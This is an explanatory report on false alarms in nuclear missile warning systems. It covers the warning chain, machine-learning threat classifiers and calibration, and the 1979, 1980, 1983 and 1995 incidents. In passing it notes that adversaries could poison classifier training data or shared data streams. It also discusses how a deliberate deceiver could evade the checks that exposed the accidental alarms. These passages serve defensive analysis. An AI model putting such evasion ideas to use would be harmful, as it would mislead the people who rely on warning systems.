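# False Alarms in AI Warning Systems: Deceptive Evidence, Anomalous Inputs and Calibration Tests

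## What a warning system does and where AI enters it

A missile warning system is a network of sensors, computers and people meant to warn a government of incoming missiles early enough for it to act. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first such systems during the Cold War. Several times between 1979 and 1995, American and Russian systems warned of attacks that were not happening. A false alarm is a report of a threat that does not exist.

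Military services now want to use machine learning in these systems. This software learns from examples how to tell one kind of input from another, whereas older software follows rules written by a programmer. Machine learning can filter out many harmless events, but it can also make mistakes that its builders did not foresee. Outsiders can cause those mistakes on purpose, as researchers have shown with programs that recognise images or detect network intruders. Anyone who builds or judges such a warning system must therefore decide how strong the evidence for an alarm must be, what to do with inputs the software does not recognise, and how to test whether its stated confidence stays accurate when someone tries to deceive it.

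### From rocket plume to warning

Much of the public knowledge of the American system comes from two US senators' investigation of a run of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), divided the system into sensors, the computers and communication links that process and distribute the sensor data, and the command posts where officers judge what the data mean. The equipment has changed since then much more than the order in which data move through these parts.

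Suppose someone launches an intercontinental missile at North America. An infrared satellite detects the heat from its motor shortly after launch, and the system compares this heat signature with signatures recorded from earlier launches. Several minutes later, ground radars detect the missile itself. Radar relies on different physics from the infrared sensor, and American practice is to look for both kinds of evidence before believing in an attack, a rule called dual phenomenology. Hart and Goldwater put the whole flight at about 30 minutes. A missile fired from a submarine can arrive sooner.

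For half a century, the United States relied on the missile warning satellites of the Defense Support Program, first launched in 1970. Their sensors also detected heat from forest fires and volcanic eruptions. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026 and is about to start fielding a new generation. The satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) remain in service in the meantime. Mission Delta 4, a Space Force unit with crews in the United States, Britain and Greenland, combines satellite data with the output of early warning radars (*First Warning*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

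The rules for what happens next are partly public. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, issued an instruction on missile warning in 2011 and released a redacted copy in 2018. Peter Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, went through it point by point: Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, cautions that newer rules may have replaced it but thinks the basic design still holds. Strategic Command divides warning into three roles:

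- Detection means picking out an event, such as a launch, from the background. The background includes the aurora, solar glare, interference and all the satellites already known to be in orbit.
- Discrimination means working out from the event's characteristics, such as its direction and location, whether it threatens the United States or its interests.
- Notification means sending the result to command centres, by data link or by voice, with the who, what, when and where that a decision requires.

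The satellite is the first to detect the imaginary missile. A control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado combines the incoming data into an event report and sends it on. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, correlate the report with other information, and the NORAD commander assesses whether North America is under attack. Software does much of the work before the commander makes that assessment.

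Each of the three roles has a rate of anomalous reports (roughly, reports of things that are not what they seem). Strategic Command treats this rate as adjustable but concedes that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Some noise has the same features as a launch, so any rule strict enough to exclude all of it would also exclude some launches. Three decades earlier, Hart and Goldwater described the same balance between missing a launch and overwhelming crews with irrelevant detections, and called it a continuing problem. Strategic Command's concession is in tension with the rest of the instruction, which repeatedly demands that warning be "unambiguous". Hayes thinks the premise of a system designed around unambiguous information is often misleading, "if not delusional".

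Strategic Command also balances speed against accuracy differently for different users. Warning of an attack on North America has to be nearly free of error, because a nuclear decision may depend on it. Troops within range of a short-range missile have only a few minutes to take cover, so their commanders have adopted what the military calls "assured" warning, in which they take the fastest report available and accept that more reports will be false. Because the same infrared satellites serve both groups, Hayes worries that a fault or misjudgement in the fast regional system could spread to the slow strategic one.

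### Three levels of conference

In 1980, American command posts opened a formal conference whenever they saw any sign of a threat, or even ambiguous data. These conferences had three levels.

A missile display conference brought together the duty officers at four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate. They reviewed the data until the NORAD commander judged whether there was a threat to North America. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officials, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They tried to establish the nature of the threat and could order first steps to protect the forces, such as getting aircraft ready to take off. A missile attack conference would have added all the remaining senior officials, including the President.

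In Hart and Goldwater's counts, each higher level of conference was much rarer than the one below it. From January 1979 to the end of June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences and another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

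The warning system of 1980 handled misleading indications every day, and people dismissed nearly all of them at the lowest level. Comparable figures for today are not public. Conferences of increasing seniority still exist, and the time available for them is one of the main issues in the debate about AI.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Machine learning would usually serve as a threat classifier in this chain. The table defines the basic terms and illustrates them with invented numbers for a program that examines hot spots in satellite data.

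| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat classifier | A program that gives an input a score for how likely it is to be a threat | A program takes the brightness and movement of a hot spot and rates it as a possible missile. |
| Score | The number that the classifier gives to one input, here between 0 and 1 | A real missile gets 0.93 and a forest fire gets 0.02. |
| Threshold | The score above which the system raises an alarm | With the threshold at 0.90, the missile sets off an alarm and the fire does not. |
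| False alarm | A report of a threat when there is none | Sunlight on high cloud gets 0.95, and the system reports a missile. |
| Missed attack | No report when there is a threat | A missile with an unusually cool motor gets 0.60, and no alarm follows. |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency | Of 100 hot spots scored 0.9, about 90 turn out to be missiles. |
| Anomalous input | An input unlike the data on which the classifier was built, whatever its cause | A pipeline explosion reaches a classifier built only on missiles, fires and sunlight. |

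Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. At a threshold of 0.96, the sunlight in the table no longer causes a false alarm, but the system misses the real missile, which scored 0.93. No threshold gets both right, because the classifier scored the sunlight higher than the missile. Fixing that requires a better classifier or a second source of evidence.

A classifier might score every missile above every fire and still be badly calibrated. If only 40 of the 100 hot spots it scores close to 0.9 are missiles, an officer who reads that score as a 90% chance of a missile will be far too sure.

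Strategic Command's terms "false report" and "anomalous report" resemble terms in the table but have slightly different meanings. In regional warning, a "false report" is a released report of a missile event that did not occur or did not meet the release criteria, and a "mission failure" is an event that met the criteria but that no operator released. A correct report of a harmless space launch is therefore not a false report, and it becomes a false alarm only if a person or program mistakes the launch for an attack. An "anomalous report" is a misleading output, whereas an anomalous input is something strange that reaches the sensor, and a classifier may still score it correctly.

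### Three causes of a false alarm

A false alarm can come from a fault inside the system, a harmless event that resembles an attack, or deception. The alarm may look the same on screen in all three cases, but the remedies are very different.

Harmless look-alikes are by far the most common source of false alarms. All 3,703 routine conferences arose because sensors had detected a real physical phenomenon or because crews had repositioned or reconfigured the sensors. Computers and communications equipment produced false data much less often. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that this happened perhaps two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records.

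Two of the four threat assessment conferences began inside the system, one with simulated data that had got into NORAD's computers and one with a failed chip. The other two began with real objects, a spent rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch. Four cases are too few to give a rate, but there is a plausible reason why faults would often reach senior people. A real object that resembles an attack has to pass through detection and discrimination, where crews have seen thousands like it. A fault further down the chain can produce a finished warning without going through either step.

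A deceptive input is one that someone makes or alters to mislead the system. None of the four conferences involved deception. Past error rates are a tolerable guide to future ones for the other two causes, but not for deception. Sunlight resembles a missile only by chance, while a deceiver can search for an input that does, choose when to use it, and use it again if it works. A deceptive input also need not be anomalous, since the deceiver may want it to look ordinary. The categories can overlap. For example, an intruder who plants false data in a computer has deliberately caused an internal fault.

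### Machine learning in early warning in 2025 and 2026

Peter L. Hays, a space policy specialist (not Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute), traces automation in warning systems back to the 1950s in *On the Precipice* (2026). He notes that the first missile warning radars relied on automatic signal processing to find possible missiles in cluttered returns, and that by the 1970s automated systems were recognizing infrared signatures in satellite data. Software that learns the signatures from data is new, and there is little public evidence that it is already used in strategic warning.

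The closest example to a fielded use of AI is in the Space Force's 2026 AI framework. One of its three tiers consists of tools built for particular missions, and ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* gives as an example systems that help missile warning operators identify tracked threats. That description does not specify how widely crews use these systems, or for what. The Space Force has also fielded new processing software for infrared warning, called FORGE, which the contractor, SciTec (2025), says was accepted at Buckley on 23 September 2025. But Space Systems Command, which buys such systems for the Space Force, credits FORGE with better sensor processing and faster threat detection without mentioning machine learning, so the upgrade may not involve AI.

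More detail is available about planned systems. The best described is Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which grew out of an internal Space Force competition. Sodders (2023) put the competition's prize at $3 million and expected the program to reach operational acceptance in 2025. The program learns the speed, shape and altitude of missiles from real data. John Stengel, a director at the company, told the defence technology news outlet C4ISRNET in January 2024 that when a track does not fit, the program marks it as doubtful and leaves the decision to an operator. He said the program was built because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

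The ratio of false alarms to real launches is hard to pin down. Reim reports in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that there are about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch and that the new algorithms cut false tracks by 80 percent. If both numbers hold, about 240 would remain per launch. But a general speaking at Buckley Space Force Base in July 2025 put the unit's work over two years at thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events. At 1,200 to one, thousands of launches would come with millions of false alarms, so Reim's figure presumably counts raw tracks at a much earlier stage of processing, not warnings that reach a general or a president. The 80 percent reduction is also hard to judge without knowing what share of real missiles the software marks as doubtful, because a filter could eliminate every false track by rejecting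 everything.

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for more ambitious software that would fuse video, satellite imagery, radar and intelligence reports into a single picture of space and missile threats. The software should produce "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). The alerts could go to an analyst who acts on them, to a person who only supervises, or straight into automated workflows. This request for proposals is not a decision to use such alerts in nuclear warning, but it shows why calibration matters in practice, since no officer would be there to question a confidence score that feeds directly into another machine.

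Official statements are more guarded about nuclear decisions themselves. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making and that a human would stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Hays finds no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, lists the integration of AI among the Pentagon's current modernisation tasks, a description compatible with almost any degree of use. Hayes goes further, writing that AI applications "no doubt" supplement the warning system already. He may well be right, but he offers this as an inference and cites no particular system.

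People hope AI will give leaders more time to decide. Hays argues that if software removed false tracks and made the remaining data clearer, more decision-makers could confer for longer before anyone had to act. Messmer (2025) similarly argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that leaders with more time have more chance to de-escalate. Faster processing saves only a few seconds of a 30-minute flight, so most of the gain would have to come from people spending less time sorting out bad data.

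But Messmer also fears that a neural network (a learned model whose reasoning is hard to trace) could report an attack when there is none, to officers who have neither the time nor the information to challenge it. Hays warns that an adversary could poison the training data or manipulate the data streams that allies share, and that automation may shorten deliberation rather than lengthen it if everyone comes to expect a faster answer. Whether AI gives commanders more time to deliberate therefore depends partly on how they use the minutes it saves, which testing the software alone cannot determine.

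Messmer also worries that nuclear crises have left little data to learn from. Detection still has plenty, since crews record thousands of real launches and far more harmless events, and engineers can check a classifier's scores against what each hot spot turned out to be. But the NORAD commander has to decide whether the launches are a nuclear attack on North America, and the records contain no example of one.

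## The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

The best-documented false alarms of a missile attack occurred in the United States in November 1979 and June 1980, in the Soviet Union in September 1983, and in Russia in January 1995. The American alarms began inside NORAD's computers, while the other two began with real signals from harmless sources, sunlight in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995.

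The evidence is much better for the American alarms. Officials wrote memos within days of each one, and the government has since declassified many of those memos. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cautions that Soviet and Russian documents about accidents are "virtually nonexistent", so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents have come to light.

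### 9 November 1979: a test scenario on the live display

In 1979, NORAD was still developing 427M, the computer system that would process its missile warnings. The system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress. Engineers tested new software on the same installation that handled live warnings. On 9 November, a simulated Soviet attack from one of these tests appeared on NORAD's warning display, and the system automatically sent the same picture to the other command posts.

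The fullest account from the time is a memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter. Odom (1979), the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that NORAD's crew could not immediately tell that the attack was not real and properly began the procedures for a mass raid. At the same time, an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

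The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. But the infrared satellites and the radars were working normally, and the satellites had detected no launch and the radars no missiles. Officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds, because some sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The conference judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm.

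During the alarm, ten fighters and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, took off. Neither the President nor the Secretary of Defense was on board. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, however, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown is probably the better source, since he wrote within two weeks of the alarm and had access to the commanders, although he also had reason to reassure the President.

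In *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, traced the false attack to simulation software that was then testing the 427M computers and that "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, had reported that someone at NORAD loaded a training tape into a computer by mistake, a distortion that has lasted. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote four months after the false alarm that tests had failed to reproduce the exact failure of a device, the Message Generator Recorder. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

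The story of a careless technician with the wrong reel is partly true, because a recording was involved. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* instructed American diplomats at NATO to explain that part of a recorded test scenario had gone by mistake to commands outside NORAD headquarters. But the story leaves out the more important problem, that a test could reach the live display at all. NORAD had recognised this danger beforehand and recommended a separate computer for testing, but failed to get the money.

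After the alarm, Brown immediately forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. NORAD then spent $16 million on an off-site test facility with separate computers, a working equivalent of the system in Cheyenne Mountain. GAO concluded that this kind of false alarm should not recur because testing had moved off the live system.

A Soviet radar unit had made a similar mistake nearly two years earlier. On 13 January 1978, a senior party official was visiting a radar site in the Far East, and the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode as a demonstration, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. Podvig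 also describes an incident in March 1979 in which the Soviet system mistook a calibration trajectory of an American missile for a real one.

### The disputes about November 1979

In 2020, the National Security Archive gave a different account from Brown's in the headline to a further release of documents. According to the headline, screens had shown 1,400 Soviet missiles and after eight minutes NORAD had concluded "Attack Was Underway". The missile counts are compatible, since Brown's figure of 200 covers only missiles launched from submarines, but the conclusions are much harder to reconcile. If both accounts were right, NORAD would have decided that the attack was real at least two minutes after the conference had dismissed it.

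The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives a figure of eight minutes but reports the opposite outcome. It says test data reached the operational system for three minutes, and eight minutes passed before NORAD assessed that no strategic attack was under way. NORAD officers also told Senator Hart in December 1979 that they had seen a "very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. Most of this evidence supports Brown on the outcome, but nearly all of it comes from people with an interest in defending the system. It seems safest to say that the full assessment took six to eight minutes, which is a long time given Brzezinski's estimate that the President would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

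Historians also disagree about which alarm woke Brzezinski. Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, told the story in his 1996 memoir. Odom called at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems had reported no launches.

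Because Gates blamed exercise tapes, the Archive's 2012 account dated the call to 9 November 1979. Kimball moved it to 3 June 1980 when he revised his essay in March 2020 to reflect newly declassified documents. The June alarm fits the hour of the call, since it began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and Odom listened to that night's conference, which he called "Eerie". The June fault wrote twos in place of zeros, which probably explains the figure of 2,200 but not the figure of 250. But Kimball still blames the simulation software, which caused the November alarm.

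On 3 October 1979, the Pentagon made another early-morning call, this time to Odom himself, at four o'clock, about a missile that a radar had reported off the coast of Oregon. The object was the spent rocket body that led to one of the four threat assessment conferences. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Gates was retelling someone else's memory after many years, and his story may combine parts of several nights, so it is weak evidence for the timeline of any particular alarm.

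Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote secretly to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought this wording was insulting. He complained privately that such alarms were not rare and that officials had become complacent about them.

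### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. In June 1980, a 46-cent chip apparently failed in a communications multiplexer, the device that turned NORAD's results into messages. The multiplexer began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, so different command posts received different false numbers. NORAD's crew could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

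At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, so that they could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

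Within minutes, all the command posts decided that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater attribute this to three observations:

- No sensor had detected a missile.
- The numbers on the displays did not follow any logical sequence that a missile launch would produce.
- The command posts were receiving significantly different indications from one another.

Assistant Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew said each June alarm lasted about three minutes. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) saw no serious risk that such an error would cause a launch, because the computer worked only like a burglar alarm and had no direct part in decisions to retaliate.

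The military response outlasted the belief that an attack was under way. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but doing so triggered other procedures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off, left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

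Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The error returned at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, records that officers contained this alarm without a threat assessment conference. GAO's list of conferences includes one for 6 June, but this is probably an error, since Hart and Goldwater's list does not.

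The explanation of the fault is good but incomplete. Engineers identified the chip as the cause, and several laboratories ruled out the tarnish on its pins. In a July memo, however, Brown reported that NORAD had tested the chip and could not make it fail again. Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

The most useful change was to the messages themselves. NORAD began checking its lines with an ordinary communications test message that had no spaces for missile numbers, so a corrupted line check could no longer look like an attack. It also made several other changes:

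- New software traced each message through its preparation, to make sure that what went out matched what had gone in.
- A new display showed NORAD's crew what the other command posts were receiving, and an alarm sounded if the equipment sent a message that contained missile numbers.
- The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they must compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft.

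Two days after the 3 June alarm, Brzezinski (1980) circulated a White House fact sheet that describes a further, temporary measure called "Voice Tell". This secure telephone link stayed open between the command centres so that officers could override a false computer warning by talking to one another.

Officials disagreed about how much these repairs had settled. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alarm, but he was confident that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, wanted an outside commission because he thought the Joint Chiefs and the Strategic Air Command should not review the problem alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, later said that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting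 that they had designed parts of the system badly. He also pointed out that if the same alarm had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test, more nervous officers might have launched the bombers. Both American alarms came in calm conditions, so they did not test whether Brown's human safeguards would work in a crisis.

### 26 September 1983: sunlight on high cloud

The Soviet alarm came from a new satellite system called Oko, which the armed forces had formally accepted only in December 1982. Its satellites viewed American missile fields at a grazing angle, close to the edge of the Earth's disc. The designers chose this angle to reduce glare. Sunlight reflected off the ground had to cross a long stretch of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of its infrared. A missile soon climbs above most of the air, so its plume would stand out.

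This design failed for two reasons, according to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. The first was probably high cloud above Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Light from high clouds passes through much less air on its way to a satellite, so the atmosphere could not filter it out. The second was the position of the sun. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up, near the highest point of its orbit. The date was close to the autumn equinox, and the satellite, Malmstrom and the sun lay on a straight line, in that order. Sunlight could therefore glance off the clouds directly towards the sensor, as it would off a mirror. Clouds normally scatter light in all directions, so only a little reaches any one place. This reflection sent the sensor many times more light, which could be mistaken for the hot gas of a missile.

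Forden and colleagues call this a guess based on their own analysis. It agrees with the official Soviet investigation, which reportedly found that the software had wrongly processed a signal in difficult lighting.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellites' command centre south of Moscow that night. The computer reported one launch, then four more as other clouds reflected the light. Several launches together counted as a missile attack. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the operators saw no missiles in the picture from the satellite's sensors. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

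Petrov had other reasons to doubt the alarm besides the missing visual confirmation. He did not expect a surprise attack, even though relations with the United States were very bad. He thought an American attack would be massive and that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and possibly unreliable. A computer that detected only bright spots could not have made these judgements about American intentions and Soviet engineering.

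Petrov could not wait long for radar to show whether the attack was real. Soviet radars detected warheads only after they had risen above the horizon, which gave about 15 minutes' warning. The satellites were meant to extend this to about 30 minutes. So for roughly the first half of a missile's flight, only the satellites could have detected it.

The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began to use a satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above the same point on the equator, as a backup to the others. It viewed the American missile fields from above the eastern Atlantic, at a very different angle. Sunlight cannot produce a mirror-like reflection towards both viewpoints at once, so at least one satellite would always have a clear view. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. Petrov believed that the investigators tried to make him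 a scapegoat for equipment that the authorities had rushed into service.

### Did Petrov prevent a war?

The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) gives the standard account, in which only Petrov, an overnight officer who doubted the alert, stopped the Soviets from launching their missiles. Kimball adds that, by Petrov's own later account, he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow.

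Podvig thinks this version is wrong on several points. He made his case in a 2022 article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project and developed it in his 2025 paper. His central claim is that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, rather than launch on warning, which means firing missiles as soon as sensors report an attack. In the 1980s it was moving towards launching while an attack was still in progress, but even then, he argues, it would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory.

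Petrov was one of several people between the computer and a launch. The computer passed the alarm up the chain automatically, whatever he thought of it. It went to the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and Podvig found no evidence that the General Staff was considering any action. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If every level had believed the alarm, the leadership could have issued what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which would have removed that restriction. The launch itself would have required another order.

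Podvig's account of the procedure is persuasive, and it makes it very unlikely that one mistaken phone call from Petrov would have started a war. It is less certain that frightened leaders would have followed the procedure. At a tense moment, a preliminary command would also have removed an important barrier to launching. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack. In 2000, he and two others called the incident "all but disastrous".

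His reassurance may also apply less well to Russia today. Since 2020, official Russian doctrine has allowed the use of nuclear weapons if reliable data show that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision extended this to massive launches of air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have changed little and that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, but he cannot be sure from public documents.

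### 25 January 1995: a rocket that Norway had announced

The Black Brant XII was a four-stage research rocket carrying instruments to study the upper atmosphere. Scientists launched it towards the North Pole from Andøya in northern Norway at about 06:24 UTC. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, which brought it into view of a Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk on the Kola peninsula. By all indications, the warning system raised an alarm. In the usual account, the rocket looked like the start of an American nuclear attack.

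Norway had given more than a month's notice. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project reproduces the letter that the Norwegian foreign ministry sent to foreign missions in Oslo on 21 December 1994. In it, the ministry announced three rocket launches between 15 January and 10 February, gave the possible launch times, and listed the areas where each stage would fall so that ships could avoid them. The last stage of the Black Brant would come down in the Arctic Ocean, at more than 85 degrees north. The ministry said it needed no reply.

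Podvig thinks this notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps not the early-warning command centre either. But someone may have registered the letter and expected nothing unusual. Andøya had already launched more than 600 rockets, all much smaller than this one, and the letter gave the rocket's type and number of stages without pointing out the difference in size. Better delivery would solve the problem if the letter got lost, but if someone read it and filed it as routine, the notice also needs to tell radar operators what the launch will look like. Norway updated its notification procedures afterwards.

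It is also unclear how far up the chain of command the alarm went. The news agency Interfax, citing a defence ministry source, reported that day that Russian missile defences had intercepted the rocket. Russia had no missile defences in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase, a terminal known as Cheget, to confer with military leaders during the incident.

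Many accounts repeat Yeltsin's claim, but Podvig doubts it. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on 25 January, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the next day. Even if the conference took place, standard procedure allowed at most the preliminary command, and no account suggests that anyone gave it. It is also not firmly established how long Russian officers needed to recognise the rocket as harmless. Continued tracking would have helped them, because the rocket was not heading for Russia.

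### What accidents can teach about deception

These alarms show which checks exposed an accidental alarm, but some of those checks would be much weaker against someone who knew about them. Nobody is known to have caused any of the alarms on purpose, so they provide no estimate of how often deception would work.

The easiest check to defeat is the search for incoherent data. In June 1980, the random twos were recognisable as an error because the numbers made no sense and differed between command posts. A deceiver would send every post the same plausible numbers. The November 1979 alarm was closer to deception in this respect, because people had written the test scenario to resemble an attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the display as showing an unmistakable all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and missiles. NORAD's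 crew could not tell from the display that the attack was false, so they needed the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. The same check would have exposed an intruder who put that scenario on the display, unless the intruder could also falsify or cut off the sensor data.

Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles is also unreliable. It worked because the number of bright clouds over Montana had nothing to do with American war plans. His explanation is now famous, so anyone faking an attack could show more missiles. A second viewing angle is a more reliable defence because it depends on the geometry of reflected light, but it protects only against glare. It can't filter out a real rocket, which is visible from every direction.

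The 1995 false alarm is the hardest of the four to prevent with better sensors, because the radar correctly detected a large rocket. A second sensor of a different kind would have confirmed the detection. Only knowing the rocket's purpose or where it would land could show that it was harmless. Advance notice provides some of this information, but a warning centre has to decide how much to trust notice from a possible adversary.

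Petrov and the American crews doubted their alarms partly because they did not expect an attack that day. A deceiver would therefore time a false alarm for a crisis, when officers are less likely to doubt it, so Sagan's concern about jumpier officers applies more strongly to deliberate alarms than to accidental ones.

The opposite danger is that people dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" after the command posts had recognised the June data as false. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it, but had no answer. Soviet crews were used to ignoring their equipment. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. Their scepticism was fortunate that day, but an attacker who could encourage such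 scepticism would have much to gain.

Finally, investigators may not be able to tell an intrusion from a fault. NORAD had full access to its own equipment and still could not reproduce the failure of November 1979. There is no sign of sabotage in that case, but a skilled intruder could cause a failure that is similarly hard to explain. A government that had just received a false warning would need to know very quickly whether someone had sent it.

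| Alarm | What the system showed | What contradicted it | Time to recognition | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | A mass attack, including over 200 submarine-launched missiles; a later account gives 1,400 missiles in all | Satellites and radars were working and detected nothing | Anomalies within about a minute; full assessment in under six minutes by Brown's account, eight by another | Restrictions on connecting the test computer, then a separate test facility |
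| 3 and 6 June 1980, United States | Changing numbers of submarine-launched and intercontinental missiles | Silent sensors, illogical numbers, and different data at different command posts | Minutes; Bartholomew put each alarm at about three | Line checks without missile numbers, checks on outgoing messages, and comparison with direct sensor data |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Five missile launches from the United States | No missiles in the visual picture, and an implausibly small attack | Apparently minutes; exact time uncertain | A second viewing angle from geostationary orbit, and new filters |
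| 25 January 1995, Russia | A large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast | Norway's advance notice, which probably did not reach the radar crew, and a path towards the Arctic Ocean | Not firmly established | New Norwegian notification procedures |

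## How strong the evidence must be before an alarm is believed

Petrov and the American duty officers had to use their judgement to weigh what their screens showed against how unlikely an attack seemed. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, combines the same two considerations to calculate how likely an alarm is to be real. If attacks are rare enough, almost every alarm is false, even from an excellent warning system.

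### Bayes' rule and the base rate

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance of an attack for every four chances of no attack, which is a probability of 20%. In this form, the rule is a single multiplication:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The odds of an attack before the alarm come from the base rate, which is the share of attacks among the events the system examines. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is during an attack than without one. For a simple alarm, it equals the hit rate (the share of attacks that set off the alarm) divided by the false alarm rate (the share of harmless events that set it off).

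The classic account of what this means for warning systems is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which applied the rule to software that looks for intruders in computer networks. Axelsson began with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Among a million people, the test would pick out 99 of the 100 who are sick, along with 9,999 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People who forget how rare the disease is and think the chance is 99% commit the base-rate fallacy.

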